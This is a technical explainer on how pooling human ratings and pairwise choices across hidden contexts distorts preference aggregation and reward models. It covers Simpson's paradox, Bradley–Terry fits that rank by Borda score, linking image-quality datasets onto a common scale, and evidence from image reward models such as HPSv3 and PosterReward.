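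In the first example, both images were rated in the same mixture of contexts. When the mixtures differ, a level shift can make the wrong model rank first, as in the earlier example with slides and phone backgrounds.

| Model | Harsher context | Milder context | Ratings from harsher context | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 3.5 | 80% | 2.7 |
| B | 2.3 | 3.3 | 20% | 3.1 |

A scores 0.2 higher than B in both contexts, but its pooled average is 0.4 lower because most of its ratings come from the context where people rate more harshly. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It can be avoided by averaging each model's ratings within each context, then combining those averages using the same context weights for both models. If the two contexts are weighted equally, A gets 3.0 and B gets 2.8, and A leads by 0.2 under any other shared weights too. This requires no new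 ratings, only a record of the context for each existing one.

Equal weighting doesn't settle the comparison between X and Y in the same way, because their order depends on which weights the researcher picks.

A reward model trained to predict scores has the same limits. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a model that minimizes squared error without information about the context will predict each item's average score over the contexts. But the proof assumes the same mix of contexts for every item. With the shares in the table, the model would predict a higher score for B.

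### Hidden context and the Borda theorem

Side-by-side choices avoid the problem with A and B, at least when people compare the two models directly, because the level shift cancels out. But combining choices from several contexts produces something quite different from an average rating.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the model fitted to those choices. It could be the intended use, the instructions, the annotator's identity, the day of the week or even a momentary lapse. A standard Bradley–Terry fit gives each image a single score, so all of the context is hidden.

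Their main theorem is that a Bradley–Terry fit to such choices ranks items by Borda score, an item's average rate of winning against the other items. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the eighteenth century. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the core of the mathematics to a 1929 paper on tournament results by Ernst Zermelo and gives a short proof that goes roughly as follows.

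1. For each pair of items, combine the choices from all contexts into one win rate. If everyone prefers A on phones and B on T-shirts, and 60% of the comparisons are for phones, A's win rate against B is 0.6.
2. The fit searches for the scores that make the observed choices most likely. At the best fit, nudging one item's score up or down slightly brings no improvement. With the Bradley–Terry formula, this happens exactly when the item's predicted win rates, added over all its opponents, equal its observed win rates added over the same opponents.
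3. Each item's predicted average win rate therefore equals its Borda score. Predictions for individual pairs can still be badly wrong, as long as the errors for each item cancel out.
4. Raising a score raises the predicted chance of winning against every opponent, so an item with a higher score has a higher predicted average win rate. By step 3 it also has a higher Borda score, and the two orders match. (Two items don't face quite the same opponents, since neither faces itself, but counting each item as tied with itself fixes this.)

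For the theorem, Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up and the same mixture of contexts for every pair. Halpern and colleagues allow some items to come up more often than others, and those items then count for more as opponents in the Borda score. But if raters compare A with C only on phones and B with C only on T-shirts, the theorem no longer applies, and the fit compares A with B using judgments made in different contexts.

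The theorem also assumes that each item can receive any score. A leaderboard meets this assumption, but a reward model computes every score from the same parameters, so changing one image's score changes others. According to Halpern and colleagues, this constraint can do more harm than Borda scoring itself. Researchers have constructed cases in which every annotator prefers one response to another, but a simple reward model ranks them in the opposite order.

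### How a third image can change the winner

Another example has three new images, again called X, Y and Z. In the context that supplies 60% of the comparisons, everyone ranks them X, Y, Z. In the context that supplies the other 40%, everyone ranks them Y, Z, X. The last column of the table shows the best Bradley–Terry fit when every pair appears equally often.

| Result | Observed rate | Rate predicted by the fit |
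|---|---|---|
| X beats Y | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| X beats Z | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Y beats Z | 1.00 | 0.82 |

X ranks first when the data include only X and Y, because it wins 60% of the time. Adding Z brings the sum of X's win rates to 0.6 + 0.6, or 1.2, and the sum of Y's to 0.4 + 1.0, or 1.4. Y now ranks first, and the fit predicts that Y will beat X 58% of the time, although people prefer X in 60% of comparisons. Nobody's opinion of X or Y has changed, but Y moves ahead because it beats Z in both contexts, while X loses to Z in one of them.

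In both rankings Z comes directly below Y, as a slightly worse copy of Y would. The developer of Y could therefore overtake X by entering a second, slightly worse version of the same model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studies gains in rank from this kind of strategic nomination, which means entering extra models to help another one. It tests a count that gives one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. In the example, this count would keep X ahead of Y, by 0.73 to 0.70. But it requires a complete ranking from each voter, so leaderboards would have to approximate it, because they usually collect votes on single pairs.

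The order also depends on how often people compare each pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that when no set of scores can reproduce the observed win rates, Bradley–Terry finds the closest match, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. In the example, X and Y tie if half of all comparisons are between X and Y and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs. If people compare X with Y more often than that, X ranks first. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not remove this dependence.

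*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to estimate how much different groups liked each answer. It then calculated Borda scores as if people had compared the answers in pairs. Including some answers in more comparisons than others could change the order for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. The 20% is only a rough guide for image ratings, because these were survey answers and nobody compared them in pairs.

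Image leaderboards have the same weakness in principle. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points out that a leaderboard that fits one Bradley–Terry model to votes from people with different tasks is effectively using Borda scores. A model's position on Arena may therefore depend partly on which other models are there. This makes no difference if the leading model wins by a wide margin in nearly every context, but it could easily matter for models a few points apart.

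Sometimes the pooled choices don't form a consistent ranking. Suppose three equally common contexts rank three images, from best to worst, as XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each two thirds of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of two thirds corresponds to a lead of 0.69 points, so matching all three win rates would require X to score 2.08 points higher than itself, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three images the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

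Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same win rates to explain why a more detailed reward model can fit worse in one respect. A model that distinguishes between more images loses less information about them, but the win rates among those images may then contain more cycles that no single score can fit. In their experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate level of detail often gave the best overall fit. A bigger network may therefore not help a reward model that predicts people's choices poorly, because the pooled choices may conflict.

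### A mild majority against a strong minority

A Borda score is also an average over contexts, but it averages positions instead of ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that averaging the share of the other images that an image beats in each context gives the same score. Y beats half of the others in the first context and all of them in the second, so its average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, which is half of its total of 1.4. How far an image is ahead or behind doesn't affect the score.

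Suppose people rate a busy collage 3.2 and a plain picture 3.0 for use on slides. As phone backgrounds, they rate the collage only 1.0, because it makes icons hard to find, and the plain picture 4.0. If 60% of comparisons are for slides and the rest are for phone backgrounds, and everyone picks the image they would rate higher, the collage wins 60% of the votes. But its average rating across those comparisons is 2.32, against 3.40 for the plain picture.

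Siththaranjan and colleagues give the more serious example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, but a minority badly needs the information. Training on pooled choices makes the chatbot leave the grants out, although including them would do more good on average.

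Noise in people's choices can reduce this problem. Someone who barely prefers the collage will sometimes pick the plain picture, while someone who can't find their icons will almost never pick the collage. If people chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with one rating point as one unit, the collage would get only 35% of the votes, and the better picture would win. So the choices contain some information about how strong people's preferences are, but how much depends on how noisy the choices are, which researchers rarely know.

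Pooled choices may also favour images that nobody minds over images that some people love. Shirali and colleagues give an example with summary length. One third of readers want long summaries (utilities of 4 for long, 1 for medium and 0 for short), one third want short ones (the reverse), and one third slightly prefer medium ones (1 for medium and 0 for the others). Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. But if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, medium summaries beat each of the others 50.3% of the time and rank first. A reward model trained on choices from many uses might similarly score an image that is passable for every use above one that is superb on a T-shirt.

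Ignoring strength of preference isn't always bad, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. On a rating scale, an annotator who wants more influence can also give every image a 1 or a 5. But people can manipulate choices too, since under Borda scoring they can gain by misreporting which image they prefer.

### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

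Even a more sophisticated method than Bradley–Terry cannot, in general, recover strength of preference from anonymous choices, where nobody knows which answers came from the same person or context. Either of the two sets of ratings below could have produced the example with X, Y and Z.

| Image | First set: 60% context | First set: 40% context | First set: average | Second set: 60% context | Second set: 40% context | Second set: average |
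|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.80 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 2.26 |
| Y | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.40 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.40 |
| Z | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.60 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.80 |

Both sets give the rankings X, Y, Z and Y, Z, X, so if people always pick the image they rate higher, both sets produce the same choices. But X has the highest average rating in the first set, and Y has the highest in the second. Bradley–Terry ranks Y first in both, and any other method that uses only the choices must also give the same result for both. In the first set, X also wins a majority of votes against each of the other images, so the Bradley–Terry ranking conflicts with both the average ratings and the majority vote.

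Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such choices, even with unlimited data. Their result assumes that people always pick the item they prefer in their context. Shirali and colleagues extended it to people who choose with some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and showed that two items and two types of user are enough to cause the problem.

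Suppose that in one population everyone prefers picture A to picture B by 0.08 units. In another, 80% of people prefer A by 0.6 and the other 20% prefer B by 4. A wins 52% of the votes in both populations, but the second population prefers B by 0.32 on average. Vote share and average preference can differ in direction because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out when preferences are strong. A preference of 4 units already gives B a 98% chance of winning, so even if the minority felt twice as strongly, A's vote share would hardly fall.

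Shirali and colleagues proved that standard estimation methods, which fit a model by minimizing its total error over the data, also can't reliably use anonymous choices to estimate how much preferences vary between users. Improving the estimate of the average would require that variance, because wide disagreement tends to pull vote shares towards 50%.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives three possible explanations for an even split in votes. Everyone may be undecided in the same way, half of the people may firmly prefer each option, or people may have no preference and pick at random because they have to choose. The votes look the same in all three cases, but the first calls for collecting more votes, the second for serving the two groups separately, and the third for asking a different question.

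Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to detect hidden context in anonymous choices. Their model gives each item a range of scores instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset of chatbot answers in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version of the model, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the researchers trained it on the helpfulness judgements, 77% when they used the harmlessness judgements, and 53% when they pooled the two.

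That fall is a correct sign that the data mixes answers to different questions. But the method assumes a particular shape for the range and assumes that one item's score varies independently of another's. Anonymous choices can't confirm these assumptions, and the result depends partly on them, so it is more useful as a warning than as a measurement.

The same experiment measured how pooling affects an ordinary reward model, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on helpfulness judgements scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 52.4% of cases. The figure was 3.7% for a model trained on harmlessness judgements and 25.1% for one trained on both. Image datasets that mix judgements of beauty with judgements of accuracy may produce a similar unintended compromise that depends on how much data there is of each kind.

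### What a second answer adds

Researchers can recover some of the missing information by asking the same person more than once. Saravanan and colleagues derive a simple formula for this:

lasting disagreement = 2 × (rate at which two people differ − rate at which one person differs from their own earlier answer)

Lasting disagreement is 0 if everyone has the same chance of picking each option, and 1 if half of the people always pick one option and the rest always pick the other. For the cathedral pictures, which split people 75 to 25, two people picked at random differ 37.5% of the time. Lasting disagreement is therefore 0.75 if the split comes from firm tastes, and 0 if it comes from instability, because each person's repeated choices then differ just as often.

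Letting annotators abstain can identify those who have no preference, which repeating a question can't do. Saravanan and colleagues need both repeated questions and an option to abstain to distinguish all three explanations for an even split. They tested their method only on synthetic data, and it assumes that an annotator's second answer is independent of the first. Annotators who remember their first answer will appear to have firmer preferences than they do.

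Recovering the average strength of preference takes more answers from each person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) assumes that each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula on each task, with a known amount of noise. If someone picks A in 8 of 10 comparisons, the formula implies a preference of log(8/2), or 1.39. But if someone picks A all ten times, it implies an infinite preference, and no average that included it would be finite.

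One of Aiyer and Shao's solutions replaces the logarithm with sums of fractions. For ten wins it gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or 2.93. For eight wins and two losses it gives the sum up to 1/8 minus the sum up to 1/2, or 1.22. One person's estimate may be too high or too low, but the bias in the average over many people shrinks very quickly as the number of repeats grows. If the gap between the two closest models is halved, each person therefore needs only a fixed number of extra repeats, and they proved that no method can improve on this rate. A simpler method, which caps each estimate at the largest possible preference, can require about four times as many repeats when the gap is halved.

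Existing leaderboards have far too few repeats. Aiyer and Shao cite an early Arena dataset of votes on chatbots, in which about 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, or fewer than three each, and those votes weren't repeats of the same comparison. Even if someone were asked ten times which of two hedgehog images they prefer, their answers probably wouldn't be independent.

Stronger assumptions can reduce the number of questions each person has to answer. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) assumes that how much someone likes an item is a weighted sum of the item's known features, with weights that differ between people. For images, the features might be brightness and the amount of empty space. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how those weights vary across the population, but one is not. It can also help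 to ask people to pick the best of three items or to record how long they take to answer.

Shirali and colleagues aim only to correct partly for variation in preferences, which they estimate from pairs of answers by the same person. The dataset just has to record which answers came from the same annotator, and this takes almost no extra work if the researchers plan for it.

### How much is lost

These impossibility results don't mean that pooled choices usually give the wrong answer. Gölz and colleagues measure the worst case using distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of what the method picks. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each item, and use β for how decisively people choose. If β is 5, someone with a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B picks A about 99% of the time.

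They proved that with one comparison per person, every method has a distortion of at least roughly β/2 in some cases. When β is 5, the exact bound is about 2.5, so the best item can be two and a half times as good on average as the one the method picks. For Borda scoring, and therefore Bradley–Terry, the worst case is at least about twice as bad when β is large. Their distortion can be far worse when developers use the scores to train a generator while keeping it close to its original behaviour, as they commonly do.

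Typical losses may be much smaller. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user who wanted long, short and medium-length chatbot answers, and trained an ordinary reward model on their pooled choices. The model agreed with the true average preference on 89.6% of test pairs. A method that used labels from every type of user raised this to 93.9%. The users were artificial, so these figures are weak evidence about real images, but even quite sharp disagreement about length lowered the model's accuracy only moderately.

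### When simple averaging is right

There is a strong case for averaging ratings when a developer has to pick one image or model for everyone. If the ratings come from the same mixture of contexts as real use, the pooled average estimates how satisfied users will be on average, so the option with the highest average should satisfy them most overall. This holds even if nobody recorded the contexts and an image suits some uses better than others.

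There is also a technical argument for aiming at the average. Shirali and colleagues show that, under fairly weak conditions, combining people's utilities in any way other than a weighted sum makes the best item depend on facts that can't be learned from their choices. For example, adding five points to all of one person's utilities doesn't change that person's choices. It also doesn't change how items rank by average, because every average rises equally. But it may change which person is worst off, so a rule that protects the worst-off person could pick a different item. Among weighted sums, equal weights are the natural default unless there is a reason to count some people more.

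This argument supports the average as a goal, but it doesn't show that Bradley–Terry reaches it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry ranks items by average utility if context changes each item's utility by an independent random amount from the same distribution. That may be roughly true for ordinary pictures of similar subjects. The condition fails if one picture suits every use moderately well and another is superb on phones and useless on T-shirts. Averaging scores doesn't need this condition, but it assumes that a step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as a step from 4 to 5, and that one person's 4 means the same as another's.

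The mixture is harder to justify in practice. Arena's voters bring their own prompts and purposes, so its votes may match the mixture of uses among its visitors fairly well, but they probably don't match the uses of a T-shirt printing company's customers. Ratings from paid annotators who didn't write the prompts may not match the uses of any real group, though a developer with no information about future uses may have nothing better.

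Average satisfaction may also be the wrong aim. Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about fairness would choose the first. This hardly matters for phone backgrounds, because a user who dislikes a picture can generate another. It matters more if a model regularly portrays one group of people badly, since the same users are worse off each time.

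A single average is only necessary if everyone has to receive the same image. In the first example, where 60% of people want phone backgrounds, giving everyone X produces an average rating of 3.04. Giving X to the people who want phone backgrounds and Y to those who want T-shirts raises the average to 3.36.

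## Putting data from different contexts on one scale or into one training set

Handling each use separately requires enough ratings for every use, which is expensive. Researchers therefore often combine data from several contexts, either by converting all the scores to one scale or by training one model on all the data. Converting scores is the older approach and comes from research on image quality, where people judge how badly blur, noise or compression has damaged a picture.

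### Linking scales through shared images

The creators of LIVE aligned the scales of their seven sessions by having people rate some of the images again. They then used the new scores to rescale the old ones linearly, according to Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk.

This method is called linking. Images that people rate under both old and new conditions show how to convert one scale to the other, and researchers can apply the same conversion to images that nobody rated again. The conversion is often a straight line:

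new score = a × old score + b

Changing b corrects a level shift, and changing a corrects a stretched scale. A converted score can fall outside the range that annotators used. *Learning to Rank for Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2013) reports that LIVE's realigned scores run from −3 to 112 and describes them as more precise than the originals.

Linking two sets of ratings can require few new comparisons. In *COLORNET*, Zerman, Rana and Smolic (2019) combined two collections of photographs that people had judged for colourfulness, one with scores for 84 photographs and one with side-by-side choices among 96. Three experts then compared 24 of the photographs, 12 from each collection. The resulting formula for converting scores in the first collection was 0.875 × old score + 1.435, so a photograph with a score of 5 moved to 5.81. Three judges are very few, but people probably agree fairly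 well about a quality as simple as colourfulness.

*Unifying Image Quality Assessment Datasets* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) linked 23 datasets with more than 500,000 images in total. The researchers kept ratings from 40 people, who each scored the same 919 images, about 40 from each dataset. They fitted a flexible curve that always rises, rather than a straight line. When they varied the number of shared images, the error stopped falling at about 25 to 35 per dataset.

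A common shortcut is to skip the new ratings and rescale each dataset's existing ratings to the same average and spread. This assumes that the datasets contain equally good images, which is often false. Yang and colleagues found that almost every image in LIVE is worse than those in another dataset, UHD-IQA. Rescaling would score the best images in LIVE as high as the best in UHD-IQA.

The researchers also compared the shortcut with linking the datasets. They trained HyperIQA, a model that predicts image quality, and tested it on a pool of images from datasets it had not seen. Its predictions had a rank correlation with people's ratings of 0.539 when it was trained on a single dataset, 0.537 when it was trained on five datasets combined by the shortcut, and 0.571 when it was trained on the same five datasets linked. So on this test, adding four datasets improved the predictions only when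 the researchers put them on a common scale.

### What linking cannot repair

Suppose one group of people rates four images for use in slides, and another group rates the same four as phone backgrounds. The table shows two possible sets of phone ratings. Each "converted" column shows the slide ratings converted to the phone scale using the best-fitting straight line.

| Shared image | Slide | Phone, stretched scale | Slide, converted | Phone, reordering | Slide, converted |
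|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| D | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

With the stretched scale, the line is phone rating = 2 × slide rating − 2.5, and it fits perfectly. It can convert ratings for images that only one group rated. Suppose image E got 2.8 as a slide and image F got 2.9 as a phone background. E's rating converts to a phone rating of 3.1, so people would probably prefer E on a phone, even though its original rating was lower.

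With the reordering, the best line is 1.2 × slide rating − 0.3. It gets the average right, but it is wrong by 1.2 points for both B and C, and it puts D first when people prefer C. A curve that always rises wouldn't solve this, because it would keep the images in their slide order. To change the order, the researchers would have to use something besides the rating, such as how much empty space each picture has, and they would then be modeling people's preferences rather than converting a scale.

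Shared images also show how the contexts differ. If the two sets of ratings lie close to a rising line or curve, the difference is mostly in how people use the scale. If the ratings are scattered more widely than noise can explain, people rank the images differently. In the example, a miss of 1.2 would be far too large to attribute to chance if each average had a standard error of 0.2. With only three ratings per image, as in the experiment by Dutta and colleagues, the standard error would be nearer 0.6, and four shared images would not be enough to distinguish a change in ranking from noise.

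Yang and colleagues' fits varied widely between datasets. On held-out shared images, the converted scores explained 92% of the variance in the new ratings for SPAQ, but only 45% for TID2013 and 32% for KADID. The average across datasets was 75%. Three other ways of fitting the curve hardly did better on KADID, so the choice of curve is probably not the problem. The original annotators may have ranked those images differently from the new ones, or the ratings may be noisy. Each figure also comes from only about ten images.

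Before measuring the average fit, the researchers dropped three of their 26 datasets, which were among the least likely to fit. Two had scores based on side-by-side choices, which may not be comparable between different scenes. The third, AADB, was about beauty, not technical quality. They kept AVA, which is also about beauty, because its scores closely followed technical quality. This is a sensible way to build a scale of technical quality, but because datasets were chosen partly for their agreement, the good average fit doesn't show that contexts usually agree.

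The new ratings also have a context. Yang and colleagues explained the scale to each participant and told them to focus on technical quality, so a converted score estimates how people given those instructions would rate the image. If researchers linked phone ratings and T-shirt ratings through a session about general quality, the combined scores would describe general quality and might not apply to either phones or T-shirts.

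### Joining scores and choices

Linking can also combine ratings with side-by-side choices. Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality*, merged four datasets with a total of 4,159 images, including 380 high-dynamic-range images for very bright screens. Three of the datasets had ratings, and the fourth, TID2013, had choices. Twenty people made 6,000 new comparisons, many of them between images from different datasets. Creating TID2013 had taken far more comparisons, over 500,000.

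The researchers assume that every image has one true quality and that all the experiments measure it. They choose the units so that an image one unit better than another wins 75% of comparisons, which means an image two units better wins 91%. They convert ratings to quality with a separate straight line for each dataset that has ratings, and they set the quality of every undamaged original to zero. They then search for the qualities and lines that make all the ratings and choices, old and new, most likely.

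Suppose a compressed photograph in TID2013 has a quality of −2. In the new comparisons, a picture rated 60 in another dataset beats it 75% of the time, and a picture rated 40 in that dataset loses to it 75% of the time. A 75% win rate corresponds to a difference of one unit, so the two pictures have qualities of −1 and −3. Twenty rating points therefore correspond to two units, and the line that converts ratings to qualities is 0.1 × rating − 7. It gives a picture rated 55 a quality of −1.5, even if that picture was never compared with another.

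Mikhailiuk and colleagues tested the scale by building it from four fifths of the comparisons between datasets and using it to predict the rest. The rank correlation averaged 0.71, against 0.56 for an older method that links datasets through automatic quality measures. When two images were at least one unit apart, the scale correctly predicted the winner 97% of the time. The researchers had left out data too inconsistent with their own measurements, so these results also come from datasets suitable for linking.

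They also trained a neural network on the four datasets without the new comparisons. It learned one common score and a separate line for converting that score to each dataset's scale. The common score had a correlation of only 0.27 with people's choices between images from different datasets. The network could fit each dataset separately without learning how the datasets related to one another, because its training data had no information about that.

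### Reward models trained on mixed data

Reward models avoid part of this problem because they usually learn from choices between images, and a context that raises or lowers all ratings equally doesn't change which image people choose. Developers can therefore put comparisons from different contexts into one training set without linking them. Context is still a problem when it changes which image people prefer, because the training set then contains conflicting choices.

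To train the final HPSv3 model, Ma and colleagues combined their own data with parts of two older collections, Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward, for a total of about 1.5 million pairs.

| Source | Pairs | Who chose |
|---|---|---|
| New comparisons, including real photographs | 652,000 | Annotators |
| Selection from HPDv2, an earlier dataset | 250,000 | Annotators |
| Pick-a-Pic | 350,000 | Users of an image generator |
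| ImageReward | 120,000 | Annotators |
| Midjourney | 150,000 | Users of an image generator |

(Ma and colleagues count the first two rows as one source, HPDv3, so they describe four sources.)

They then trained the same kind of model separately on each of three older datasets. The next table shows how often each model picked the image that people preferred.

| Training data | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test |
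|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 only | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% | 66.6% |
| ImageReward only | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% | 63.4% |
| Pick-a-Pic only | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Mixture | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

On each of the first three tests, the best model trained on a single dataset was the one trained on data from the same source as the test. The model trained on the mixture beat these models by 1.3 to 3.1 percentage points. Its lead on the HPDv3 test was much larger, but only the mixture contained HPDv3 data, so that result is weak evidence about the effect of mixing.

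The smaller gains are hard to interpret because the mixture was much bigger than any single dataset, and Ma and colleagues did not compare it with an equally large dataset from one context. Still, the data from other contexts may have helped. The mixture contained only 350,000 of Pick-a-Pic's roughly 584,000 pairs. If the Pick-a-Pic model used the whole training set, as it seems to have done, the model trained on the mixture predicted Pick-a-Pic users' choices better with fewer examples of those choices.

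This is not very surprising, because people in almost any context dislike a hand with seven fingers. A comparison that trains a model to detect extra fingers is therefore useful in almost every context. It is harder to say what happens when people's preferences differ between contexts.

Ma and colleagues probably reduced such disagreement when they selected the data. They chose the pairs from HPDv2 with a filtering model they had trained on hand-picked, high-quality examples. If the filter favoured choices that matched those examples, the older annotators' standards would look more like the newer ones than they were.

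### General images and posters

Posters are a clearer case of conflicting standards. A poster with a beautiful picture and a misspelled title is a bad poster, but someone judging general appeal may not care much about the title. In *PosterReward*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on general images, on posters and on both.

The general training data was a sample of 100,000 pairs from HPDv3. Three AI models labeled the poster pairs, judging each pair twice with the images' positions swapped. The researchers kept a pair if at least five of the six verdicts agreed. Four human experts checked 1,000 of these pairs. At least three experts agreed with the AI label on 78.6% of them, and at least three disagreed on 10.7%. The experts were split on the rest.

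For the poster tests, four professional annotators compared 1,223 pairs of posters from newer image generators (the "advanced" test) and 517 pairs from older ones (the "basic" test). At least three of the four agreed on each pair.

| Training data | General test | Advanced posters | Basic posters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33,000 poster pairs | 63.0% | 84.9% | 81.9% |
| 70,000 poster pairs | 63.9% | 84.6% | 83.0% |
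| 100,000 general pairs | 75.8% | 34.1% | 57.0% |
| General + 33,000 poster pairs | 76.9% | 84.5% | 80.8% |
| General + 70,000 poster pairs | 77.1% | 85.0% | 83.9% |

The general model picked the poster that professionals preferred in only 34.1% of the 1,223 pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Always choosing the poster it scored lower would have been right 65.9% of the time. With this many pairs, the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The qualities the model had learned to score highly in general images tended to be ones that professionals disliked in these posters.

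One possible cause is fine detail. In another experiment, Lai and colleagues used HPSv3 to train an image generator, and the generator began to fill its posters with small illegible text, like the credits at the bottom of a film poster. Perhaps HPSv3 treats this text as rich detail because it was trained on general images.

Despite this conflict, mixing the data did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Adding general images to the 70,000 poster pairs changed accuracy by 0.4 points on advanced posters and 0.9 points on basic ones, or about five pairs in each test. Adding them to the smaller poster set lowered accuracy by a similarly negligible amount. The mixed models were also slightly better on general images than the model trained only on general images.

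This is likely because the model can distinguish posters from other images. The prompt asks for a poster, and the picture usually has a large title across it. A neural network can learn to give spelling and layout a lot of weight when there is a title and to judge a picture of a lake differently, without a compromise between the two standards.

### Beauty and fidelity to the prompt

A model can't do this as easily when people judge the same pictures by different standards. *HPSv3++* (2026), which describes a successor to HPSv3, comes closer to this case. The researchers used one recent model, Qwen-Image, to generate six images for each of about 185,000 prompts. Annotators picked the best and worst of the six for fidelity to the prompt and, separately, for beauty, which included realism and freedom from obvious flaws. Each best image and its corresponding worst image formed a training pair.

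The researchers describe fidelity and beauty as "often conflicting". This is plausible, since the prettiest picture of a red cube on a blue sphere may have the colours swapped. But they don't report how often the two conflict, which they could work out from their own data by counting how often annotators chose the same image as best for beauty and worst for fidelity.

In the first stage of training, the researchers used annotators' choices about beauty and their choices about fidelity to train a model that gives each image a single score. The model received no information about which of the two questions each choice answered.

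The researchers also wanted to preserve what the model had learned from HPDv3. At each training step, they calculated one adjustment to the model that would better fit the new choices and another that would better fit the old ones. If the two conflicted, they removed the part of the new adjustment that worked against the old one. This method doesn't address conflicts between beauty and fidelity within the new data.

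| Model | HPDv3 test | Beauty test | Fidelity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HPSv3 | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 with a newer underlying network | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After the first stage | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After the second stage | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

The first stage started from the version with the newer network and improved it by 7.5 points on beauty and 12.4 on fidelity. A single score can therefore improve on both standards, even if they partly conflict. Accuracy on the older HPDv3 test fell by about a point, which may be a small effect of mixing the data or just chance.

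But these results don't show how much accuracy the model lost by learning both standards at once. Measuring that would require training one model only on beauty and another only on fidelity, which the researchers don't report doing. Compared with the original HPSv3, the first stage gained 6.5 points on fidelity and only 0.2 on beauty. The score may have become a compromise that favours fidelity, but the underlying network also changed, which could explain the difference too.

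The second stage provides some evidence against a strong conflict between beauty and fidelity. The only human choices used in this stage were about beauty, yet the model's accuracy on fidelity rose by 8.3 points. If beautiful images were usually unfaithful, more training on beauty should have made the model worse at judging fidelity. However, the researchers also trained the model in this stage to rank images from different generators and gave it extra information, so the beauty choices may not have caused the improvement.

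Cleaning the data may also have hidden some conflicts. The researchers discarded an annotator's choice if two automated judges, one of them HPSv3, both disagreed with it. Suppose the prettier of two images ignores half of the prompt. An annotator asked about beauty should pick it, but judges with a more general standard may choose the other image, and cleaning would then remove the correct answer about beauty. Cleaning reduced the beauty pairs from about 164,000 to 117,000 and the fidelity pairs from 145,000 to 95,000, though many of the removed pairs were presumably mistakes.

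### When the context is hidden

The intended use is even harder for a model to detect than the question that annotators answered. Suppose people compare the same two pictures for the prompt "a hedgehog". 60% imagine using the picture on a slide and choose A, while 40% imagine using it as a phone background and choose B. If nobody records the intended use, the training data will contain opposite answers for the same prompt and images.

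With the Bradley–Terry formula, the best fit puts A ahead by 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% chance that someone chooses A. That matches the overall share of votes, but the model scores A above B whatever the use. This order is right for 60% of the choices, which means always for slides and never for phones. A bigger network or another million choices in the same proportions would not change this. (With more than two images, the fit follows Borda scores, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved.)

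An overall accuracy figure can easily hide such a failure. Suppose the use reverses people's preference in only one pair out of ten. A model that isn't told the use then gets 40% of that tenth wrong, which lowers its accuracy by 4 percentage points. If the larger training set raises accuracy by 4 points for everyone, the pooled model has the same overall accuracy as separate models would. But it is 4 points better for slides and 6 points worse for phones, because it gets the whole tenth wrong for people who want phone backgrounds.

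Keeping only pairs that people agree on makes this problem harder to detect. For the newly annotated part of their data, Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs that had a confidence of at least 95% after 9 to 19 annotators had judged them. If people are split 60 to 40 over a pair because they imagine different uses, eight or more out of nine annotators will agree only about 7% of the time. The filter is a reasonable way to remove careless answers, but it would also remove most of these pairs from the training data, and from any test set filtered in a similar way, even though they are the best evidence that annotators imagined different uses.

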